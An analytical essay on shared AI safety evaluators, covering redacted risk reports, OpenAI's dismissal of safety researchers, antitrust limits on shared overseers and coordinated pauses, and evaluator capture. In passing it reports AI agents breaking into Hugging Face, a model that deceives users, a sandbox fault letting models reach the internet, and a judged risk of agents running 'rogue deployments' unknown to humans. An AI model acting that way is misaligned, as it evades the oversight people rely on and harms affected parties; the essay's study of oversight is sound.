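Secrecy can also hide facts of little use to a competitor. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Knowing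 this would probably not help a rival build a better model, but a government deciding how quickly to act would want to know it.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full November report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

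Byrne has a point, because Anthropic's stated reason is an argument against publishing the evidence, not against showing it to a committee of MPs, which does not train AI models. Members and their staff could still leak the report, and few of them could interpret the data without help. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy as METR, would be a better reader and could check the conclusion. Two independent judgements would be more convincing than one, though this would not satisfy Cotra, who argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone relies on opaque judgement.

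### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Companies also worry about what their own employees tell an overseer. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company's statement that the three had gone "outside established company procedures" and broken its trust.

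The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

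OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides may be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send or how. Neither side has suggested that METR passed anything on to a competitor.

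Whatever the truth about the dismissals, other employees will have noticed them. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged people from speaking freely about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they can tell an evaluator without committing misconduct will probably say less in interviews, which are one of the few ways an evaluator can learn what the company's documents leave out.

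A company could remove most of this uncertainty with a written rule that employees may tell a named evaluator anything relevant to safety, apart from listed exceptions. The evaluator, not the employee, would then be responsible for keeping the information secret. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff to speak openly with METR's team is close to such a rule. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo's team protects OpenAI's secrets better but does little to reduce the uncertainty for employees who aren't on it. OpenAI has some reason for caution with METR, which also works inside its main competitor.

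### Separate teams or one common team

A shared overseer can limit leaks by giving each client its own team. Suppose six companies need six evaluators each, and each evaluator has a 1% chance per year of leaking what they know about any given company. With separate teams, six people know each company's secrets, and the chance of a leak at a particular company is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6% a year. If all 36 evaluators worked on every company, the chance would be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. The 1% is invented, but the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Separate teams also prevent most carry-over, as long as people don't move between them.

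If a separate, isolated team oversees each company, nobody can compare the companies. Each team will form its own idea of a low risk or a decent safeguard, and a team that has only ever seen one developer may come to think that developer's habits are normal. METR avoided this in the spring by examining models from four companies in one exercise. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Four isolated teams could each have reported on one company, but they would have struggled to tell whether its problems were unusual.

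A compromise would be to keep the six teams and add three people who read all their findings. Nine people would then know each company's secrets, and the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. This risk seems reasonable in return for being able to compare the companies' safeguards. It could be lower if the teams removed training details and release dates before passing on their findings, since comparing safeguards seldom requires them.

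The three should not advise any company, because most of the damage from carry-over comes through advice. They could write the comparison and leave each team to discuss the results with its own client. They would also know more of the industry's secrets than almost anyone else, so thieves would target them and developers would want to hire them. Their contracts should probably bar them from working for any of the six for at least a year after they leave, by which time most of what they know will be out of date.

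## Competition law when rivals share an overseer

An overseer can get its clients into trouble under competition law (antitrust law in the US) even if it keeps all their secrets from the public. A US statute bars one person from holding certain senior posts at two competing companies, however discreet that person is. American and European law also forbid rivals to coordinate through a go-between, and an overseer that talks to all of them every week could easily become one.

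### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). The Commission and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law, and to establish a violation neither has to prove that the person passed on a secret or that customers suffered. The usual remedy is for the person to give up one of the posts.

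The ban applies if each corporation's capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, its net worth) exceed a threshold that the FTC adjusts every year. For 2026 it is $54,402,000. Companies that hardly compete are exempt. The ban doesn't apply if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 or under 2% of its total sales, or if both companies' competing sales are under 4% of their respective total sales.

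Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to the same customers, so none of the exceptions is likely to help them. Meta might be different because it earns most of its money from advertising, and its sales in competition with Anthropic could be under 2% of its total. Sharing an officer might therefore be lawful for Anthropic and Meta but not for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The design of the post depends more on how the statute defines an officer. *15 USC 19*, as published by OpenJurist, defines one as someone "elected or chosen by the Board of Directors". The ban covered only directors until Congress extended it to these officers in 1990, according to the official notes published by govinfo. It is therefore probably illegal for the boards of two rivals to appoint the same chief safety officer, even if the officer works part-time and is on neither company's payroll. If the chief executives made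 the appointments instead, the officer would fall outside the wording, though a court might look harder at an arrangement designed to avoid it.

A contracted auditor is probably safe. A board committee may well choose the auditor, but the auditor gives an opinion on the company from outside and holds no office in it. Large accounting firms audit competitors on this basis.

Supplying a different person to each developer does not necessarily avoid the ban. The Justice Department and the FTC hold that "person" includes organisations, so an investment firm can break the ban by putting one employee on A's board and another on B's. In 2023 the FTC applied Section 8 to the private equity firm Quantum and stopped it from taking a seat on the board of EQT, a competing gas producer. In January 2025 both agencies argued, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that companies cannot avoid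 the ban by using board observers, who attend meetings without a vote. Few courts have ruled on the agencies' view of organisations, and the best-known cases concern directors. But a firm that supplied board-appointed safety officers to two developers would be taking a risk, and an information barrier between them might not remove it, since Section 8 has no exception for barriers.

| Design | Probably inside the ban? |
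|---|---|
| One expert sits on the boards of two rivals | Yes |
| Two rivals' boards appoint the same chief safety officer | Yes |
| One firm supplies a different board-appointed officer to each rival | The agencies would probably say so; courts have hardly tested it |
| Two chief executives hire the same safety adviser | Probably not |
| Two rivals hire the same auditor or evaluator | Probably not |

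Under the White House Accord, each company is to have an independent board committee on safety. Few people understand frontier AI and are free to join a board, so two companies may well want to appoint the same person. Having the same person on both boards would be the clearest breach of competition law.

A company can also become a competitor after the appointment, for example if a chipmaker starts selling its own frontier models. The statute then gives the officer a year to leave one of the posts (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 19*).

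### Coordination through a go-between

Section 8 concerns who holds a post. The other risk, which lawyers call hub-and-spoke coordination, comes from what people say, and it applies to auditors and evaluators as much as to officers. The go-between is the hub, and its separate dealings with each rival are the spokes. Those dealings are usually lawful on their own, but they become a conspiracy among the rivals when something connects the rivals to one another. American lawyers call that connection the rim of the wheel.

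Rivals can be found to have conspired even if they never meet. In 1934 the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight by name. It demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films and stop showing those films in double bills. Most complied with much of this. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among the distributors without any direct evidence that they had agreed. It was enough that each knew the plan depended on the others and took part anyway.

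EU competition law also applies to a go-between that does not trade in the market. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, worked for producers of heat stabilisers, chemicals used in making plastics, while they fixed prices and shared out customers. It organised and attended their meetings, collected and distributed their sales figures, and offered to mediate their disputes. The European Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009. AC-Treuhand argued that the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements did not apply to it because it had never sold stabilisers. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument because the consultancy had knowingly helped the cartel and its services were meant to serve the cartel's aims.

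An honest safety overseer has no such aims, but some of its activities are similar. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked four rivals the same questions and compared their answers. Such an exercise stays lawful because of its purpose and the kind of information that reaches the other companies.

A developer might also have to answer for an overseer's conduct. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a contractor in Latvia helped several companies prepare bids for the same public contract and used one company's bid to set the prices in the others. The Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's collusion if the contractor was really working under the company's direction, if the company knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. A developer that hires a shared overseer would be wise to forbid it, in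 writing, to carry commercial information between clients, because a developer that never raised the subject would find it harder to say that it had not foreseen the problem.

### A delayed model and a faulty test environment

Suppose companies A and B both plan to release a model in March. A's model sometimes deceives its users, so A postpones its release until June. B has unsolved problems too but is afraid to let A get ahead. Their shared overseer tells B that A will not release anything before June, and B decides to wait as well.

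Both models may be safer as a result. But B's customers wait three months longer for a new model because B has learned something that competitors normally keep from each other. If the overseer told B without A's knowledge, and B only reacted to the news, an American plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement between the two. The case would be much stronger if A had asked the overseer to pass the message on, or if the overseer had then told A that B would wait too. At that point each company knows the other's plan and is relying on it. European courts may require less evidence, since a single exchange of sensitive information can be enough, and they presume that a company that took part and stayed in the market used what it learned.

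Now suppose the overseer tells B about a fault in a type of test environment that lets a model use the connection for installing software to reach the internet. B learns how to close the gap, but not when A will release a model or what A will charge. B can still release its own model in March, and it might even finish testing sooner.

A careless safety warning can reveal a rival's release plans. If the overseer tells developer B that "A found this last week in its next flagship model", B can infer that A may be late. The overseer should leave out the company, the model and the date, and preferably send the same written warning to all its clients, so that it can later show exactly what it told them. It should also let each client decide what to do. If A and B agree through the overseer that neither will release a model until both have fixed the fault, they are coordinating their release dates.

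### An overseer who can trigger a pause

Some people want overseers to coordinate delays openly, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why this is legally dangerous. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, normally including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves and hear no justification for them. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

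Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend than an open agreement among the developers. But one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work, so a court could see the separate contracts as a single agreement. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and checks that everyone has stopped, would also give a plaintiff the evidence they need.

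Much of the legal risk comes from letting one company's results stop another company's work. If the auditor could stop only the model that had failed, a company would pause because of its own results, and its rivals would be free to carry on. A shared overseer with only that power would be much easier to defend under competition law, although it would do little to ease a company's fear of falling behind if it paused.

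A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks frontier AI could be different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government is sympathetic.

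### Requests for an exemption

The calls to slow AI development differed in what they requested. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including senior executives, signed an open letter to the US government, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Its central request was for support in developing the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (*Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, MLex, 2026).

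In September, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Kitson (2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*) reports that OpenAI had by then been working on safety with both rivals for several weeks.

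Less than a week after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. Huamani reports that they argue Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies the same day formed an illegal agreement to slow down, which makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for an exemption. The theory resembles *Interstate Circuit* in that both involve an invitation that everyone could see and a series of acceptances. An obvious weakness is that a chief executive who publicly agrees that the industry should slow down has not necessarily promised a competitor anything.

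The most detailed attempt at an exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July. Banks presented it largely as a defence against Chinese espionage, in a statement from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but it covers much more than spying. The risks on its list include AI that escapes human oversight and AI that improves itself. The bill would permit two things:

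- exchanging information or assistance about these risks, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with them;
- agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI for that purpose, if the parties first notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and its purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The clause on exchanging information does not protect price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts. The notices would stay secret. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

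The bill would make a shared overseer's warning about test environments clearly lawful. It would give less protection to sharing the news that A is running late, because B would have to show that it used the news only for security, which is hard if the news also helped B choose a launch date. If the two companies agreed to wait, they would have to notify the Justice Department first. The bill exempts exchanges and agreements but does not mention people who hold two posts, so a board-appointed officer at two rivals would probably still break Section 8.

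AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction. An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had proposed a similar exemption in June. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

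Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad and reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) consider the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

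These critics have a point about a joint slowdown, which would suit companies that are already ahead. Their objection is much weaker against sharing a warning about a test environment, and an exemption could cover such warnings without covering slowdowns.

By November, Amodei was calling for a law that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Such a law would solve the antitrust problem more cleanly, because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The White House Accord does not offer this protection because it is voluntary, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' informal approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful.

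### What companies could ask the agencies now

Neither federal agency appears to have issued guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry in 2026 into replacing them. Several respondents asked for protection for work on AI safety.

Companies may not need to wait for a decision on an antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than people might expect from the waiver debate. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed it but thought guidance would help. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it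 currently intends to challenge a plan.

A shared overseer could request such a letter before it starts work. In the request, the overseer would describe who appoints its staff, what they may tell each client and whether a failed test at one company has any effect on another. The answer would settle some questions that no court seems to have decided, such as whether an outside safety officer counts as an officer under Section 8 and whether separate contracts with one auditor can amount to an agreement among its clients. But it would settle them only for the Justice Department, and a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could still sue.

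## How overseers come to side with those they oversee

An overseer can keep every client's secrets, obey competition law and accept no fee, and still end up siding with its clients. This kind of capture doesn't require dishonesty. An overseer who gradually comes to trust a company's explanations too much can report sincerely and still be wrong in the company's favour.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, while others imagined working for an outsider who did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. None of the auditors stood to gain anything, so the imagined role was enough to change their judgement. In real audits, auditors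 can face lawsuits over their mistakes, which may make them more careful, but they also have years to start seeing things as the client does.

An overseer who takes no fee can still need the company's permission to return, have friends there, hope to work there or share the beliefs of the people who run it.

### The need for continued access

METR openly discussed its need for access in the Frontier Risk Report, its spring exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged that wanting good relations with the companies had shaped the process. It left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparing the companies with one another.

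METR's assurance to readers about redactions covers only what the companies removed, so it would not cover a criticism that the evaluator had already decided not to make.

Despite the restraint, METR reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside such companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But an unwelcome conclusion is easier to state about four companies together than about one. Without comparisons, each company could tell itself that the worst findings applied mainly to the others.

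An evaluator may hold back a finding to keep its access. Suppose METR might lose access to a company's next model if it published one embarrassing detail. That model could be far more dangerous than the current one, so leaving out the detail seems a small sacrifice. But the same argument will apply to the next model and the one after that. An evaluator that accepts it every time will keep its access but never publish anything the company would really mind.

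Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot prevent a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. A disclosure rule can't do much about this, since every evaluator wants to be invited back. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would help more. In the meantime, evaluators could extend METR's transparency rule to their own choices by stating in every report whether they left anything out to preserve a relationship and whether including it would change any conclusion.

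### Friends and shared offices

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

In September, Gyges argued that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic and gave these ties as the most serious reason. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, or if their managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be. Gyges also thinks "capture" is the wrong word, because METR was never meaningfully independent.

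Family ties have also drawn attention. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing matters, but so does when the parties began discussing the seat, which the reply leaves open.

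None of this shows that an evaluator went easy on anyone. The best-known evidence that working closely with a company makes an overseer more deferential comes from banking. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed employees and delivered a confidential report in 2009. A number of them believed that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. One claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

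This testimony came after a disaster, when it was easy to see what the examiners should have done, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who kept more distance from their banks. But the examiners had public salaries and legal powers, which METR's team at Anthropic lacks, and colleagues still thought the examiners had become too deferential. This makes Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to bank examiners less reassuring.

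Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra joined in 2011 and worked on the team that supervised Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest and later said that her superiors had pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her after about seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and excerpts became public in 2014.

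Segarra said the pressure came from people at her own institution, not from Goldman. The same could happen at a shared overseer if a sceptical evaluator inside one developer wrote a harsh finding and a manager who deals with all six companies softened it. Recruiting sceptics would achieve little without a rule that lets them publish a dissent over their managers' objections.

### The hope of a job with the client

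The clearest example of this problem so far is the evaluator on METR's November assessment who was discussing a job with Anthropic. AEF-1's checklist missed those talks, and AEF-1 doesn't cover recent employment or past consulting either.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of people who moved in the other direction. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the published safety account of its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Neither case is evidence of leniency, and someone who has worked at a company may know best where to look for problems. But readers should be able to consider these histories. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks contributors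 about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Research on the revolving door, the movement of people between overseers and the companies they oversee, has had mixed results. Credit analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies.

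In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about accounting misrepresentation. Overall, the evidence suggested that the prospect of a private job made the lawyers more aggressive, presumably because winning hard cases would impress a law firm.

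The difference may depend on who is hiring. The analysts went to work for companies they had rated, whereas a law firm that hires an SEC lawyer may never have been the target of that lawyer's cases. An evaluator at an AI developer could be in either position. A safety team might want to hire someone who had found a dangerous flaw in its models. But if the flaw had delayed a release or embarrassed the head of the team, the team might prefer another candidate.

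Paying the overseer's staff well should reduce the temptation. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. Most public regulators can't pay that much. But base salaries don't include shares, which at a successful developer can be worth much more than the salary.

### Shared beliefs

An overseer may also agree with its clients because both learned to think about AI in the same places. The legal scholar James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they respect and people they know socially. Regulators can adopt an industry's view this way while sincerely believing it serves the public.

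Complaints about AI evaluators usually concern their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for ties to both the movement and the AI companies. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluation groups too close to the top developers.

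Gyges traces several of the connections. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR separated, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles there. Coefficient Giving had also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

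The evaluators also share people with one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, has worked for OpenAI, a research centre with effective altruist funding and a charity connected with the movement.

Ties to effective altruism and ties to the companies need not bias an evaluator in the same direction. People in the movement tend to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, so an evaluator from that background may be more alarmed than the average scientist. The worry about leniency is that an evaluator may believe powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that it is better for careful companies to build it first. That evaluator would accept a careful company's argument for releasing its next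 model more easily than someone who doubted either belief. A common background can also affect which dangers an evaluator thinks are worth examining. METR concentrates on the loss of human control over AI, while someone who cared most about harm to teenagers or workers might examine different things at the same company.

The obvious defence is that the people who worried about loss of control early are the ones who learned how to test for it. Excluding people who hold their beliefs would rule out much of the available expertise. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests a better remedy, that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside the AI companies, who come from "a different milieu" and gain much less from faster progress, could then draw their own conclusions. Publication would also make it easier to see which evaluators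 are too friendly to the companies. Redactions limit the benefit of publishing.

### METR's replies and its conflict-of-interest policy

METR's defenders say that AI research has always been a small and close-knit field. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials also consider former employees of frontier developers well suited to evaluating what models can do. These points explain why the ties exist, but not how readers should take them into account.

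Bak-Coleman quotes the main test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. They then ask themselves, if METR published all this, "would a reasonable person not affiliated with METR have materially less trust" in the result?

This test is demanding, and it covers friendships and job talks that a checklist could miss. But METR's own staff have to imagine how a reasonable person would react. People who share an office with company employees are used to such ties and may underestimate how strange they look to everyone else. The test also starts with the conflicts of individual staff, while much of the criticism is about the institution's funders, building and leadership.

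METR has also been more modest about its role than some of its supporters. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that METR did not claim to have audited anything or to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". According to the statement, METR's priority was to develop the science of evaluations for others to use. Gyges's objection to the comparison with banking supervisors is therefore mainly for Amodei, who made the comparison, to answer. But METR now works inside two of the leading developers and publishes judgements on their risks, so it can't rely on the old disclaimer for much longer.

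Gyges's remaining objections would apply even to an evaluator with no friends in the industry. METR tells journalists that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's published reviews are the best evidence against the charge of capture. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided both statements. But METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to the company. Either the risk was low or METR and Anthropic share a blind spot, and an outsider can't tell which from the reviews alone. A review that found the risk unacceptable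 would be a stronger sign of independence.

### What several clients change

A shared overseer knows how several companies handle the same problem, so it is harder for one of them to claim that "everyone does it this way." It can also survive losing a client, because its staff would still have frontier models to study at other companies. Both advantages depend on the overseer being willing to use them. METR saw four companies side by side in the spring but, by its own account, avoided comparing them in order to stay on good terms with them.

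Researchers can use American bank supervision to see how much the choice of overseer matters. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which often take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks. Because the turns followed a schedule, neither supervisor could choose to examine the weaker banks.

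Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and held more capital relative to their risks when the federal supervisor was in charge. The leniency seems to have been harmful, since banks failed more often where the state supervisor was more lenient relative to the federal one.

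The study linked the difference between state and federal supervisors to how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. It did not find that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A state official may hesitate to restrict a bank that lends to half the businesses in town. In AI, a government that depends on one national developer might be lenient for a similar reason. An overseer with clients in several places may find it easier to be strict with any one of them, although federal and state supervisors differ in too many ways for the study to prove this.

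The researchers could detect the leniency only because two supervisors examined the same banks. If one organisation oversaw all six signatories of the White House Accord, nobody would have a second set of ratings to compare with its own. If it had absorbed the industry's outlook, that would affect its judgement of every company, and each favourable report would seem to confirm the others. Six separate overseers could easily share the same blind spot while looking independent if they recruited from the same few institutions and had the same donors.

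Sharing an evaluator also changes how the prospect of a job might bias their assessments. An evaluator who assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI and hopes to join Anthropic has no reason to be lenient with OpenAI. If they behaved like the credit analysts, their report would make Anthropic look safer than OpenAI. OpenAI would then have good reason to object, so rivals may watch a shared overseer for favouritism. They have much less reason to complain if the overseer is too lenient with all of them.

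### Rotation, cooling-off periods and recusal

Accounting firms commonly move partners off a client after a fixed number of years so that familiarity doesn't make them lenient. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang tested the practice in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). They used data from China, where the rules limit a partner to five consecutive years with a client. They measured how often auditors made a company correct its draft accounts before publication. Outsiders normally can't see these corrections.

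Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The newcomer may have noticed things that the old partner had stopped seeing. The departing partner probably expected the newcomer to read the files and didn't want to leave anything embarrassing in them. Worse drafts are an unlikely explanation, because companies would have had to write them just when their auditors were changing. The improvement appeared only around the change of partner, so the study is not evidence that rotation keeps an auditor alert in the years between changes.

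The five-year limit would be too long for AI, where an evaluator could see several generations of models in two years. But evaluators who rotated often between rivals would carry secrets from one to the next unless they took a break between clients, and breaks require more staff. Suppose six developers each have a team of six evaluators, and every evaluator spends two years with a client and then one year on research that needs no confidential access. A third of the staff would be between clients at any time, so filling the 36 places would take 54 people, compared with METR's entire staff of about 35.

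Cooling-off periods are easier to arrange. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the supervisor. A similar clause in evaluators' contracts would make them less tempted to please a client in the hope of an immediate job. If the clause covered all six companies, many good candidates might refuse to become evaluators, since they would expect to work at one of those companies later. A ban limited to the companies they have examined seems enough for most evaluators, particularly if the overseer pays part of their salary during the ban. Evaluators should also have to report any job talks with a client as soon as the talks begin, and leave the assessment unless they end them.

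The number of people from the companies who can serve depends heavily on whether a tie to a rival counts as a conflict. Imagine a pool of 60 qualified people, half of whom have worked for one of the six developers in the past four years, five at each. If the overseer keeps people away only from their own former employers, it can choose from 55 people for every company. If it also excludes anyone with a recent tie to a competitor, only 30 people remain for 36 places. In such a small field, the sensible rule is to exclude people from judging their former employers and to disclose their ties to rivals.

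People excluded from a decision can still share what they know. Under the rules that two American heart associations use for medical guidelines, an expert with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman cites these rules for how they treat competitors, but they would also suit former employees. Someone who had recently left OpenAI could explain to METR's team how a training run works there, while others decided what the evidence meant.

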